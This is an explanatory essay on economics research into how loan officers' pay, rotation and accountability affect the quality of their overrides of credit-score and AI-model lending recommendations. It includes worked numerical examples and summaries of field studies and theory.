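# How loan officers' pay, rotation and accountability affect the quality of their overrides

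## Overrides of credit recommendations and how their quality is measured

A loan officer works for a bank or other lender, assesses loan applications, and either decides on them or recommends a decision. Many officers see a credit score, an internal rating (the lender's own risk grade for the borrower) or the output of an AI model. This comes with a recommendation on whether to lend, and often on how much, at what interest rate and for how long. An override is a decision that departs from that recommendation.

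Lenders permit overrides because an officer who has talked to the applicant may have information that the model lacks. But the officer may also override the model to meet a monthly target or help an acquaintance. Economists have studied three features of the job that could make overrides better or worse: how the lender pays its officers, how long a borrower stays with the same officer, and what happens to the officer when a loan fails. Most of this research is on lending without modern AI, and much of it includes no data on overrides.

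### The path of one application

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a licensed lender in Zhejiang, China, handles a small firm's loan application. A customer officer, who does not decide on applications, helps the firm's owner fill in the form and collects the firm's financial statements. An AI model combines these with more than 20,000 variables from sources such as the central bank's credit registry and commercial data vendors, then issues a report that recommends approval or rejection and gives an amount, a rate and a term. The report includes all three even when it recommends rejection, because a person makes the final decision. A randomly chosen loan officer meets the owner and the customer officer online for about half an hour, decides whether to approve the loan and on what terms, and writes down the reasons.

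The form holds mostly hard information, facts that others can record and check, such as income or repayment history. In the meeting, officers gather soft information, meaning impressions and context that others cannot easily verify. For instance, officers at the Zhejiang lender noted that one borrower's son might contribute to repayment, and that another borrower's debts had grown because of a home renovation that was now complete. The boundary between hard and soft information can move. Filomeni, Udell and Zazzaro (2016) describe a disagreement among economists. Many hold that soft information is hard to code, store and transmit through a large bank, while others suggest that information technology has made more of it transmissible.

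The simplest way to override a recommendation is to reverse the decision to approve or reject the applicant. An officer makes a low-side override by approving an applicant whom the model would reject, and a high-side override by rejecting one whom it would approve. The names come from the cut-off score, below which a lender does not extend credit. Some lenders also set a band of scores within which a person reviews every case, according to the FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter of a US bank supervisor's manual for examiners whose text dates from 2007. Cases in such a band may have no recommendation for the officer to override.

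The officer can also accept a recommendation to lend but change the terms. In 2024, officers at the Zhejiang lender approved loans of about 162,000 yuan at 14.5% on average, whereas the model had recommended an average of about 127,000 yuan at 18.2% for the same loans.

Officers can also use their judgment earlier, before any recommendation exists. *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014) describes a large US bank where the officer checked the applicant's documents, gathered outside credit ratings and a collateral appraisal, held a long interview and then personally set the internal rating. The bank's computer derived broad guidelines for the loan terms partly from that rating, so the guidelines already reflected the officer's opinion. The officer could also adjust the score of a deserving applicant who fell short. A small branch committee that included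 the officer made the credit decision, and the bank's risk-management staff monitored local overrides.

The least visible way for loan officers to override a credit recommendation is to change the inputs to the score. *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) examines 242,011 consumer loan applications at a European bank that automatically rejected any application rated worse than the cut-off. The bank allowed no overrides, so a count of them would have been zero. Officers could, however, change the inputs and request a new rating, and they ran the scoring 1.83 times per application on average. In one case, an officer entered debts of €23,000 and received a rating of 12, one notch too weak. The officer then entered debts of €10,000 and a slightly higher income, which produced a passing rating of 11. After changing the debts to €19,000 and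 seeing the application fail again, the officer went back to €10,000 and booked the loan.

### What makes an override good

Override quality is how much better or worse the lender does because of the override than it would have done by following the recommendation. In money:

$$\text{override quality} = \text{profit under the officer's decision} - \text{profit under the recommendation}$$

Chen and colleagues use a version of this, scaled by the amount lent. Suppose, for illustration, that a lender offers one-year loans of $100,000 at 12% and pays 4% for its own funds. If a borrower repays, the lender collects $12,000 of interest, pays $4,000 in funding costs and earns $8,000. If a borrower defaults (fails to pay as agreed), the lender collects no interest and recovers only $40,000 of the principal, so it loses $64,000 including the funding cost. A rejected application earns nothing.

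The model recommends rejecting a bakery because its cash flow dipped last year. The officer establishes that the owner had closed for two months to install a new oven, approves the loan, and the bakery repays. That override was worth $8,000. The model also recommends rejecting a garage. The officer, one loan short of the month's target, approves it on the strength of the owner's confident manner, and the garage defaults. That override cost $64,000. High-side overrides reverse the signs:

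| Recommendation | Officer's decision | Borrower | Override quality | Does the lender see the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject | Approve | Repays | +$8,000 | Yes |
| Reject | Approve | Defaults | −$64,000 | Yes |
| Approve | Reject | Would have repaid | −$8,000 | No |
| Approve | Reject | Would have defaulted | +$64,000 | No |

On these numbers, one bad low-side override loses as much as eight good ones earn, so approving a rejected applicant is profitable on average only if the chance of default is below one in nine. A lender can judge override quality only over many loans, because a sound decision can still end in default. If the model put the bakery's chance of default at 20% and the story about the oven justifies an estimate of 5%, approval is worth $4,400 on average. It remains a sound decision even in the one case out of twenty where the bakery fails.

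An override rate, the share of recommendations that officers overturn, doesn't measure how much money the overrides make or lose. Suppose two officers each handle 100 applications and make ten low-side overrides, so both have a rate of 10%. The lender gains $80,000 if all ten of the first officer's borrowers repay, but loses $64,000 if two of the second officer's ten default.

Supervisors still monitor the override rate, but for a different purpose. The FDIC warns examiners that a high volume of overrides is equivalent to having no cut-off, though it accepts a temporary rise while a lender gains confidence in a new system. The San Francisco Fed's *Overrides and Second Review Process* treats frequent overrides as a sign of mismatch between the scoring system and the lender's policies. The cause can just as easily be a poor model as poor officers. At the Zhejiang lender, 61% of the approved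 loans had gone against a recommendation to reject. That rate might alarm an examiner, but it doesn't show whether the officers made or lost money by overriding the recommendations.

Default rates are more informative, but they need the right benchmark. Low-side overrides go to applicants with weak scores, so they are likely to default more often than the loans the model approved. If 2% of the model's approvals default and 6% of the overrides do, the overrides look three times as bad, but in the example above they still earn the lender $3,680 each.

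Profit also leaves out effects on people other than the lender. The San Francisco Fed points out that overrides can widen access to credit and can result in unlawful discrimination, and either could be profitable for the lender.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

When an officer rejects an applicant, nobody learns whether the applicant would have repaid, so a lender can count its high-side overrides but cannot calculate how much they saved or cost. The same gap affects scorecards, because developers build them from past borrowers, who were all approved, and then make assumptions about how rejected applicants would have behaved. The FDIC manual calls this reject inferencing and mentions a usual development sample of at least 1,000 good accounts, 1,000 bad ones and about 750 rejected applicants.

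A lender could find out how rejected applicants would have performed by lending to some of them and tracking repayment. The FDIC manual says this is too expensive when the only purpose is a better model. *Model Management Best Practices*, from FICO, the company behind the most common US credit scores, suggests that lenders with many high-side overrides consider approving a small portion of them and tracking how they perform. The two positions are compatible because the model predicts that high-side applicants will repay, so this narrower trial should lose money on average only if the officers were right to refuse them.

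Privacy rules prevent the Zhejiang lender from keeping rejected applications, so Chen and colleagues studied only approved loans. The company told them that its officers rarely reject an applicant whom the model approves. If so, the model and the officer agreed on most of the missing applications, and few overrides were left out. Researchers cannot check the company's claim without the rejected applications.

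Overrides are also hard to judge on approved loans, because the lender sees only how the borrower did on the officer's terms. Suppose the model recommends $50,000 at 14%, the officer lends $100,000 at 12%, and the borrower defaults, losing the lender $64,000. If the borrower would also have defaulted on the smaller loan, and the lender had recovered the same share, the recommended loan would have lost $32,000, so the override cost the other $32,000. If the borrower would have repaid the smaller loan, it would have earned $5,000, so the override cost $69,000. Researchers have to assume how likely default would have been on the recommended terms, and Chen and colleagues assume it is the same under either set of terms. The error could go either way, because a smaller loan is easier to repay but a higher rate makes repayment harder.

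Measuring the quality of overrides also takes time, because the loans must first fall due. Chen and colleagues had to drop 6,791 of the 28,198 loans in their initial sample because some of the borrowing had not yet done so. A lender that wants to reward good overrides faces the same wait. It also has to compare officers on similar files, since an officer who receives harder ones will look worse than an equally skilled colleague. Random assignment of files solves this problem in Zhejiang, but at a bank with one officer per branch, each officer handles whoever applies there.

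### What the lender cannot check

These difficulties would matter less if officers and lenders wanted the same thing. In Agarwal and Ben-David's account of the agency problem, the lending decision depends on information that the officer collects and the lender can neither observe nor verify. If the officer reports that the bakery closed to install an oven, head office can ask for the invoice, but it has only the officer's word that the owner seemed candid and that the son will help with repayments. Head office could not tell from the report whether the officer had invented the son's promise.

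When the garage defaults, the lender loses $64,000, and the officer bears little of that loss. The officer may lose a bonus or, at worst, the job, but an employer could hardly recover $64,000 from an ordinary salary. Economists call this cap on the officer's losses limited liability. At the European bank, the officer's pay did not depend on default at all. Officers earned a fee for each successful application, and a separate portfolio unit then took over the loan.

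Incentives can also make officers too cautious. An officer who is blamed for every default and gains nothing from a good loan has a reason to reject sound applicants whom the model would approve, and the lender never sees what those high-side overrides cost it. The same officer has no reason to override the model's recommendation to reject the bakery. Forbidding overrides does not solve the problem, because it discards the soft information and still leaves the officer in control of the inputs, as the re-entered debts at the European bank show.

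A lender can change an officer's incentives in three ways. It can tie pay more closely to repayment and less to the number of loans (contract theory formally models how this changes the decision to override). It can rotate officers by routinely reassigning borrowers or branches, so that a colleague with no stake in the earlier assessment takes over the file and may discover what that assessment left out. Or it can hold officers accountable, either for how a loan turned out (outcome accountability) or for how they reached the decision (process accountability). Process accountability has an advantage for rejections because a reviewer can examine the officer's reasons even though nobody will ever learn whether the applicant would have repaid.

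### Overrides proper and discretionary lending

Direct evidence on overrides requires a machine recommendation and officers who are free to depart from it. Chen and colleagues have both for every loan in their sample. They also discuss a 2020 field experiment by Costello, Down and Mehta, who gave half of a group of trade-credit lenders more freedom to deviate from an automated system's recommendations.

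Much of the research on pay, rotation and accountability is indirect, because it studies lending where officers exercise discretion but does not compare each decision with an independent recommendation. For example, Agarwal and Ben-David compared officers whom the US bank had moved to volume-based bonuses with officers who stayed on a fixed salary. They could see applications, ratings and defaults, but the officers produced the internal ratings themselves, so these were not independent recommendations. Berg and colleagues' study falls between direct and indirect evidence, because the bank had an automated recommendation but its officers got round it by altering the inputs.

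Other studies compare loan officers with models. Chen and colleagues cite Liu (2022) and Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025), who found that machines outperformed human lenders. These findings do not settle whether overrides help, because an officer who would do worse than the model on a thousand files may still be right about the thirty on which the two disagree most, especially if the officer has met the applicant and the model uses only the application form.

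Studies of officers who had no recommendation to follow or override are still relevant to overrides. If volume pay leads officers to overlook bad news about an applicant, they will probably still want to make the loan when they are shown a score. The size of the effect is harder to generalize. An officer who sees a firm recommendation to reject may hesitate to go against it, and one who sees a recommendation to approve may stop looking for bad news. Neither reaction can occur in these studies.

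## How a pay contract changes the officer's decision to override

Suppose a loan officer cares only about money, and the lender pays the officer for each application according to its outcome. The contract consists of three payments: $w_P$ if the officer approves the loan and the borrower repays, $w_D$ if the officer approves it and the borrower defaults, and $w_0$ if the officer declines the application. The payment for declining can't depend on whether the applicant would have repaid, because nobody finds out. *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking* (Cole, Kanz and Klapper, 2011) used contracts of this form in an experiment where Indian bank officers judged past loan applications. Those officers had no machine recommendation to override, but the same arithmetic applies to officers who have one.

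### The officer's cut-off and the lender's

Let $p$ be the officer's estimate of the chance that the borrower will repay. The officer approves when the average payment for approving exceeds the payment for declining:

$$p\,w_P + (1-p)\,w_D > w_0$$

If the officer earns more from a repaid loan than from a default, this rearranges into a cut-off:

$$p > \frac{w_0 - w_D}{w_P - w_D}$$

The lender has a cut-off of its own. If it gains $G$ on a repaid loan and loses $L$ on a default, lending is profitable on average when $pG$ exceeds $(1-p)L$, which means

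$$p > \frac{L}{G+L}$$

For the bakery and the garage, the formula gives 64/(8 + 64), or about 0.89, the same limit as a one-in-nine chance of default.

The recommendation affects the officer's decision only as evidence about $p$. An officer may therefore override it because an interview has changed their estimate of $p$, or because the contract sets a different cut-off from the lender's. The lender cannot tell which from the override alone.

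If a pay contract gives the officer a lower cut-off than the lender's, the officer will make too many low-side overrides and too few high-side ones. Heavy penalties for defaults with little reward for repaid loans have the opposite effect. For example, if an officer receives 5 for a repaid loan, loses 100 for a default and gets nothing for declining, the cut-off is a repayment probability of 100/105, or about 95%, so the officer would decline an applicant with a 90% chance of repaying.

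### What an interview is worth to the officer

For example, a lender that gains $15,000 on a repaid loan and loses $60,000 on a default breaks even when the chance of repayment is 60/75, or 0.80, so it uses that as its cut-off. The scoring model estimates an applicant's chance of repaying at 0.75 and recommends denial. The officer can interview the applicant before deciding.

In a hypothetical group of twelve applicants with this score, nine would repay and three would default. Six of the nine good borrowers impress the officer in the interview, and so does one of the three bad ones. Six of the seven who impress the officer would repay, so a good interview raises $p$ to 0.857. Three of the other five would repay, so a bad interview lowers $p$ to 0.60.

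The lender wants the officer to override the recommendation after a good interview and follow it after a bad one. It would then lend to seven of the twelve applicants, gaining 90 and losing 60, for a net gain of 2.5 per application. It would lose 3.75 per application if the officer approved all twelve, and earn nothing if the officer always followed the recommendation.

Cole and colleagues used three main contracts. The table shows what each pays the officer, in rupees, for a loan that is repaid, a loan that defaults and an application that is declined, in that order. It also applies each contract to these applicants. The last column leaves out the officer's pay.

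| Contract | Officer's cut-off | After a good interview | After a bad interview | Interview's worth to the officer | Lender's result per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-powered [20, 0, 10] | 0.50 | Approves | Approves | 0 | −3.75 |
| High-powered [50, −100, 0] | 0.67 | Approves | Declines | 4.2 | +2.5 |
| Origination bonus [20, 20, 0] | None | Approves | Approves | 0 | −3.75 |

Under the low-powered contract, approving an applicant after a bad interview pays 12 rupees on average, compared with 10 for declining. The officer therefore approves whatever the interview reveals and has no financial reason to hold it. The origination bonus pays 20 rupees for any loan, so it gives the officer no financial reason to hold the interview either.

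Under the high-powered contract, an interview is valuable to the officer because its result can change the decision. Without an interview, the officer would approve the loan, since the 0.75 probability of repayment is above the cut-off of 0.67, and would expect to earn 12.5. After a bad interview, the probability falls to 0.60, and an officer who approved would lose 10 on average (0.60 × 50 − 0.40 × 100 = −10). Five in twelve interviews go badly, so avoiding that loss is worth about 4.2 per application.

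Even this contract leaves the officer more willing to lend than the lender would like. If an interview takes more than 4.2 rupees' worth of time and effort, the officer skips it and approves the applicant unseen, and the lender loses 3.75 on average. In some sessions, Cole and colleagues charged officers 3 rupees for each extra section of a loan file. At that price, the officer in this example would buy the information if it took up one section, but not two.

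### The cut-off and the stakes

A contract can have exactly the right cut-off and still give the officer little reason to look for information. Write $p^*$ for the officer's cut-off. What the officer gains by approving instead of declining is

$$(w_P - w_D)\,(p - p^*)$$

The cut-off $p^*$ determines which applicants the officer wants to approve, while how much of the officer's pay depends on being right is set by the difference between the payments for repayment and default.

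The contracts [25, −100, 0] and [20, 0, 16] both have a cut-off of 0.80, the same as the lender's. But the interview is worth 4.2 to an officer on the first contract, which penalises default, and only 0.67 to an officer on the second, because the gap in pay between repayment and default is 125 under the first and 20 under the second. An officer on the second contract would make the right decision if given the interview results, but would probably not bother to conduct the interview.

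Another weakness of the contract without a penalty is that it pays 16 for every refusal, so an officer could refuse a stack of unread files and earn nearly as much as a careful colleague. The problem is worse where officers bring in their own applicants. *Loan Origination under Soft- and Hard-Information Lending* (Inderst, 2009) rules out paying officers by the number of applications they file, because they could file bogus ones.

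A fixed salary makes all three payments equal. The officer then has no reason to approve a bad loan and, as Inderst notes, is indifferent between approving and declining. But the officer also gains nothing by finding out which loans are bad.

### Late payments and penalties nobody can collect

Payments that depend on repayment can only be made after the loan has aged. Suppose the officer values a rupee paid then at 0.8 rupees today. Impatience is only one possible reason. Cole and colleagues point out that officers may be short of credit themselves, or may expect to have left the bank by then.

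If the lender delays all three payments equally, the cut-off does not change, because the discount applies to both sides of the officer's comparison. But the payments are worth less to the officer today, so the value of the interview under the high-powered contract falls from 4.2 rupees to 3.3. An officer who finds interviewing as unpleasant as losing 4 rupees today would interview the applicant under immediate pay but would approve without an interview under delayed pay. Cole and colleagues tested this form of deferred pay, with officers receiving everything they had earned from their decisions three months later.

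The effect is different when the bonus comes early and only the penalty comes late. Suppose the lender pays 50 when the officer makes the loan and claws back 150 if the borrower defaults. The officer ends up with 50 or −100, as in the high-powered contract, but now discounts only the clawback. After a bad interview, the chance of default is 0.40, and the officer discounts the expected clawback from 60 to 48, so approving the loan brings an expected gain of 2. The cut-off probability of repayment has fallen from 0.67 to 0.58, and the interview again has no value because the officer approves the loan whatever the result.

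Deferring pay can also make an officer more careful, depending on which payment the lender defers. If the low-powered contract pays 10 today for declining and 20 later for repayment, the officer values the later payment at only 16. The cut-off rises from 0.50 to 0.625, and the officer declines after a bad interview.

Limited liability weakens penalties further. If a lender could pass the whole gain or loss on each loan to the officer, the officer's cut-off would match the lender's exactly. Cole and colleagues use this hypothetical contract as their benchmark for excessive risk-taking. No bank could enforce it, because a single default could cost an officer more than a year's earnings. The median loan in their files was about 283,000 rupees, and the median participant earned about 240,000 rupees a year.

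If the high-powered contract states a penalty of 100 but the bank can collect only 60, approving after a bad interview pays the officer 6 on average, so the officer approves. With a reward of 50, the same happens at any collectible penalty below 75. The bank could restore its preferred cut-off by cutting the reward to 15, but the interview would then be worth only 2.5 to the officer. In part of their experiment, Cole and colleagues removed the limit on what could be collected by giving officers 200 rupees at the start of a session, enough to cover the penalties from the worst possible set of decisions.

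Penalties also fall on officers who did nothing wrong. More borrowers default in a recession, however careful the officer was, and Cole and colleagues note that a bank has trouble telling bad judgment from bad luck when lending is very risky.

### When the officer must also find the customer

The officers discussed so far, including those in Cole and colleagues' experiment, did not have to look for applicants. In practice, many officers have to go out and find borrowers. In Inderst's model, finding borrowers is one of the officer's two tasks. The officer puts effort into contacting firms, which sometimes produces an application, and then privately learns something about the applicant's prospects. The average applicant is a bad risk, so the bank needs this soft information to lend at a profit, but it can observe neither the information nor the officer's effort.

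The bank therefore bases pay on what it can see. It pays a base wage if no loan results and adds a fee if the officer makes one. It pays nothing if a loan review, an internal check on loans already made, reveals that the borrower will default.

The same numbers show why the two tasks conflict. Suppose the base wage is 16, the fee is 4 and the review catches every bad loan. The payments are then [20, 0, 16], and the cut-off is at its ideal level of 0.80. Even if interviews take no effort, finding an applicant with a score of 0.75 raises the officer's expected pay by only 0.67, which gives the officer little reason to spend a day visiting firms. If the bank raises the fee to 12, finding the same applicant raises expected pay by 5. But the cut-off also falls to 16/28, or 0.57, so the officer approves the applicant even after a bad interview.

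A bank could correct this bias with a more thorough review, but Inderst finds that the bank is better off correcting only part of it. As a result, the weakest loans it makes lose money on average. As competition for borrowers grows, the bank has to reward officers more for finding borrowers, and it makes a wider range of loss-making loans.

Heider and Inderst (2012), in *Loan Prospecting*, analyze corporate lending with the same two tasks: officers must find borrowers and truthfully report what they learn about them. Competition makes prospecting more important and worsens the conflict between the tasks. The bank responds by lowering its standards, and it may disregard soft information and approve loans on hard information alone. Its officers then become salespeople, with pay that rises steeply with loan volume. In this theory, a bank can lend too much, judged by the loans themselves, even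 if its pay contract is designed correctly.

A bank may choose to throw away useful information. Suppose that it receives 100 applications, half with a score of 0.75 and half with a score of 0.90. Interviews as accurate as those above can't change the right decision for the stronger half, since even an applicant who interviews badly has a 0.82 chance of repaying. The bank earns 7.5 on each of these 50 applicants. With honest interviews, it also earns 2.5 on each of the weaker 50, for a total of 500.

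Now suppose the bank forbids overrides and pays a generous commission, which brings in 150 applications of the same mix. It rejects the weaker 75 and earns 7.5 on each of the other 75, for a total of 562.5. Before the cost of pay, the bank does better without the interviews as long as the commission raises applications by more than a third. It can't combine this commission with useful interviews, because the officers would describe every interview as good.

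This implies that a bank should not give loan officers both pay that rises steeply with loan volume and the freedom to override. Inderst gives the example of Wells Fargo, which from the 1980s sent out agents with laptops to enter borrowers' details into a scoring model and, in many cases, approve loans on the spot.

Officers who have lost the power to decide can still do harm, contrary to the assumption in Inderst's model. In that model, an officer under hard-information lending only enters facts that others can verify. The officers whom Berg and colleagues studied were in roughly that position, and they re-entered applicants' debts until the score passed. A bank that pays its officers as salespeople therefore still has to check the data they enter.

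The works by Inderst and by Heider and Inderst are purely theoretical, so they include no observed overrides. The theory has some indirect support from Agarwal and Ben-David, who found that officers on volume bonuses at the US bank gave more weight to hard information. But those officers were using their own discretion, whereas in the theory the bank decides to ignore soft information.

### Loan review as a substitute for steeper pay

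In Inderst's model, the officer's cut-off depends on the quality of the review. With a base wage of 16 and a fee of 4, an officer who approves a bad loan loses the full 20 only if the review catches it. When the review catches every bad loan, the cut-off is 0.80. When it catches only 40% of them, the officer receives 12 on average after approving a bad loan, and the cut-off falls to 0.50.

A better review can thus partly substitute for a larger penalty. The bank withholds pay that it has not yet handed over, so it doesn't need to recover money the officer has already spent. The review is also complete long before the loan falls due, which matters because Inderst doubts that waiting for full repayment would do much to discipline an officer. Inderst's results also hold when the bank can withhold only part of the pay.

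There is some evidence that banks use loan reviews to keep officers' discretion in check. According to Inderst, *Loan quality, commercial loan review and loan officer contracting* (Udell, 1989) found that banks invest more in monitoring when they delegate more authority to loan officers. Because this finding is about authority, it doesn't establish that banks with stronger reviews can use weaker financial incentives. It also concerns ordinary commercial lending rather than departures from a machine's recommendation.

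### Motives other than money

Cole and colleagues' loan officers still turned down some applicants when they were paid an origination bonus, although an officer who considered only the pay would approve every application without reading it. This suggests that they also cared about their careers or reputations. The theory behind the experiment adds such motives to the officer's financial reward.

Suppose an officer dislikes being responsible for a default as much as losing 50 rupees. With a bonus of 20 rupees per loan, approving after a bad interview has an expected value of exactly zero, and a slightly stronger dislike would make the officer decline. If the bonus rises to 30 rupees, the officer approves. The effect of a volume bonus therefore depends on its size. *Motivating Loan Officers* reaches a related conclusion by comparing a fixed salary with a payment per loan. It concludes that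 whether the payment per loan weakens the search for bad credit depends crucially on the payment's strength and on how much more the officer knows than the bank. Tests on pay data from a large commercial bank generally supported the paper's model, though they concerned lending decisions, not overrides.

Professional pride could lead an officer to read a file carefully for no reward, though officers differ a good deal in this. In Cole and colleagues' experiment, officers at the 75th percentile of effort looked at about 45% more sections of each file than those at the 25th. Officers also differ in their attitudes to risk. One who feels a loss twice as keenly as an equal gain would treat the high-powered contract's penalty of 100 as 200. That would raise the cut-off from 0.67 to 0.80, the level the lender wants.

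Fatigue makes officers less willing to interview applicants. An officer who would give up 2 rupees to avoid an interview in the morning might give up 5 by late afternoon, and would then skip an interview worth 4.2 rupees. The officer's decision without the interview depends on the cut-off. Under [50, −100, 0], the tired officer approves the applicant with a score of 0.75, against the recommendation. Under [25, −100, 0], the officer follows the recommendation and declines, so the lender forgoes the benefit of the interview but doesn't make a bad loan.

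The three payments are also the same whether or not the scoring model recommended the loan, but a manager might judge a default more harshly after an override. Suppose that an officer on the low-powered contract expects to be blamed if an override ends in default, and finds that blame as unpleasant as losing 40 rupees, but expects no blame if a recommended loan defaults. For applicants the model would reject, the cut-off rises from 0.50 to 0.83, and the officer approves them only after a good interview. For applicants the model would approve, the cut-off stays at 0.50, so the officer still approves many whom the lender would want to refuse. If the blame is twice as heavy, the cut-off for applicants the model would reject reaches 0.90, and the officer rejects them even after a good interview.

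## Pay for loan volume and monthly lending targets

In January 2005, the large US bank that Agarwal and Ben-David studied began paying about half of its small-business loan officers in New England for the loans they made. All of them had previously earned a fixed salary. Competing lenders in the region had introduced performance pay, and the bank's managers hoped a bonus would lead their own officers to look for new customers.

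The bank let its officers override its credit-score requirements, and its risk managers monitored these overrides. However, the study does not identify which loans involved an override. Studies of monthly targets at other lenders measure lending decisions and repayment but not overrides.

### The bonus and what it changed

The bank cut these officers' salaries to 80% of the old level and scored their work each month. The dollar value of their loans counted for 50% of the score, the number of loans for 25% and the speed of their decisions for 25%. *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014), an earlier version of the same study, describes the bonus scale. An officer who fell short of 80% of the previous year's performance got no bonus. Passing 80% paid $333 a month, plus $10.35 for each further percentage point up to 100%, $12.50 for each point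 above 100% and $14.50 for each point above 120%.

The 20% cut took away roughly $720 a month from an officer on an average salary of about $43,000. An officer who matched the previous year earned back $540 of that, and one who beat it by about 14% was as well off as before.

The study covers more than 30,000 applications and 130 officers over 2004 and 2005. It uses difference-in-differences, which takes the change in outcomes among officers whose pay changed and subtracts the change among officers whose pay stayed the same. This removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a stronger economy. In this table, a loan is in default if the borrower fell at least 90 days behind within a year.

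| | Fixed-salary group, 2004 to 2005 | Bonus group, 2004 to 2005 | Difference between the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications approved | 44.9% to 51.2% | 43.6% to 59.2% | +9.3 points |
| Average loan | $224,614 to $253,219 | $216,048 to $301,004 | +$56,351 |
| Loans in default | 4.15% to 4.34% | 4.20% to 5.22% | +0.83 points |

Approvals rose in both groups, so a simple before-and-after comparison would exaggerate the effect of the bonus. *Perverse Incentives at the Banks?* (Agarwal and Wang, 2009), an earlier study of the same pilot, reported before-and-after increases of 44% in the number of loans and 45% in loan size.

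In a more refined comparison, Agarwal and Ben-David compared each officer with their own record under the old pay. By this measure, the bonus led officers to make about 31% more loans, and the average loan grew by about 15%. The default rate rose by 1.2 percentage points, or 28% of the fixed-salary group's rate. The 24% increase in the paper's abstract comes from the raw default rates of 4.2% and 5.2%.

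Applications rose by less than 1% in the paper's tests, too little to distinguish from zero, although according to the abstract officers attracted new applications. Applicants' credit scores, collateral and requested amounts did not improve either. Officers paid for volume lent more to the people who were already applying, and 17% of their loans were larger than the borrower had asked for, compared with about 3% in the fixed-salary group. They also decided about three days faster, fewer approved applicants withdrew, and the officers' pay rose by about 8%.

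The evidence for extra lending is stronger than the evidence for extra defaults. Only 192 of the bonus group's 2005 loans defaulted. If loans default independently of one another, the 0.83-point difference in the table has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so it could easily be due to chance. After adding controls and allowing for shocks that hit all loans in the same month, Agarwal and Ben-David report an estimate of 1.2 points with a standard error of 0.3. The bank's risk managers also found more defaults than they had expected, though they were looking at the same loans.

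### Why loans with the same scores got worse

The approved applications in the two groups had similar credit scores, officer ratings and interest rates. This is possible because a score can't distinguish between applicants who look the same on paper.

Suppose 1,000 applicants have identical scores. Half make a good impression in the interview and would default 4% of the time, while the other half make a poor impression and would default 8% of the time. Officers on a fixed salary approve only the 500 who make a good impression. Officers on a bonus approve those 500 and another 150 who make a poor impression. They make 30% more loans and their default rate is 4.9% instead of 4%, which is close to what happened in the pilot. The average score of their borrowers is the same in both cases.

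Competition between lenders can strengthen this effect. In the 2014 version, Agarwal and Ben-David consider two applicants with equally high scores, one of whom the officer has reason to distrust. The better applicant has offers from several banks and often goes elsewhere, while the distrusted one has few alternatives and accepts. When officers start approving applicants they distrust, the bank gains borrowers with high scores but poor prospects.

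Much of this damage would not show up as overrides, even at a bank whose scoring model gave a firm recommendation on every application. An officer who distrusts a high-scoring applicant ought to make a high-side override and reject the loan, but volume pay gives the officer a reason to say nothing and approve it. The override rate would then fall, and a supervisor might take that as an improvement.

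That account depends on the officers having relied more on scores and less on their own judgment. Agarwal and Ben-David concluded that they did, both in the 2017 revision of their paper and in the version published in 2018. In the 2017 revision, the weight of the external business score in approval decisions nearly doubled under the bonus. The weight of the officer's own rating fell by two thirds, but that drop was not statistically significant.

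The 2014 version reached the opposite conclusion from the same pilot. In it, Agarwal and Ben-David removed the part of the officer's rating that the applicant's recorded characteristics could predict, and treated the rest as the officer's own opinion. The weight of that opinion in approval decisions nearly doubled, while the weight of external scores fell. Officers gave their most generous ratings to borderline applicants, whose approval depended most on the rating. If a model makes its recommendation independently of the officer, this behavior would produce more low-side overrides.

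The two versions agree that lending and defaults were higher under the bonus and that officers' ratings did not become better predictors of default. They disagree on how officers used their information. A lender that introduced volume pay would have to watch for both a fall in justified rejections and a rise in unjustified approvals, since the pilot can't establish which mattered more.

### The default model that stopped working

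Agarwal and Ben-David tested whether the defaults were predictable by building a model from the 2004 loans, using information such as credit scores, the amount requested and the value of the collateral. The model predicted defaults in 2005 for the fixed-salary group, but its predictions had no detectable relationship with defaults in the bonus group.

The failure occurred mainly in loans that were unusually large for the borrower or larger than the borrower had requested. The researchers could not detect any loss of accuracy on more ordinary loans. They suggest that the model had learned how loans perform within the old range of amounts, and that officers were now lending outside it.

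Changing officers' incentives can make override quality harder to measure. Scoring models are trained only on approved loans, so if new incentives change whom officers turn away, the same score may correspond to a higher risk. The lender would then be comparing its officers' decisions with recommendations that had become less reliable.

### Why the quality cap did not prevent the defaults

The bank reviewed officers' work after approval, and an officer could take part in the bonus program only if no more than 5% of approvals showed unsatisfactory underwriting. Agarwal and Ben-David don't explain why this cap failed to prevent the extra defaults, but its design suggests two reasons.

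First, the cap applied to underwriting, not repayment. A reviewer can check whether the officer verified the applicant's income and obtained an appraisal, but not whether the officer had a bad feeling about the owner and kept it out of the file.

Second, the deterioration was small for any one officer. About 65 officers made 3,680 loans in 2005, or about 57 each, so an increase of one percentage point in the default rate is little more than half a loan per officer per year. The cap allowed each officer about three unsatisfactory approvals, so the officers could have shared the extra defaults equally without any of them coming near the limit.

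The risk-management division could see the problem because it monitored the whole pilot. At the start of 2006 it advised management to abolish the bonus, and the bank put all its officers back on a fixed salary instead of extending the scheme to the rest.

It is harder to establish whether the bank lost money. Agarwal and Wang compared the extra fees with the higher wages and default losses, and concluded that it did. Agarwal and Ben-David were more cautious in their 2014 version. If the bank recovered between 30% and 50% of a defaulted loan, the average loan in the bonus group was profitable as long as the bank's cost of capital was below 6% to 7%. The limit for the fixed-salary group was 6.7% to 7.5%.

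The bonus group made some very poor loans. More than 10% of its loans had a predicted chance of default between 15% and 30%, whereas almost none of the fixed-salary group's loans exceeded 15%. The riskiest borrowers paid an interest rate only 2.2 percentage points above that of the safest, but the bank would have needed a margin of 12 to 21 points to cover the risk. These loans lost money on average, even if the bonus as a whole was profitable. The results come from a prosperous period, and the same loans might have done much worse in a recession.

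### Other explanations for the pilot's results

The bank had kept two personnel systems after a merger in 2001, and it introduced the bonus for officers whose records were in the acquiring bank's system. The bank therefore did not assign the bonus at random, and the two groups differed in their institutional history, although their applications, loans and salaries looked alike in 2004.

Although the two groups started from similar points, they might not have moved in parallel without the bonus. The fixed-salary group's approval rate rose by six points in 2005 with no change in pay, and whatever caused that rise could have affected the bonus group more. The timing makes this less likely. The bonus group's approvals jumped as soon as the scheme began and stayed high all year, while a gradual change in the local market would probably have produced a gradual rise. Officers had heard about the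 scheme around June 2004 and might have held loans back until January, but Agarwal and Wang found no sign that they had.

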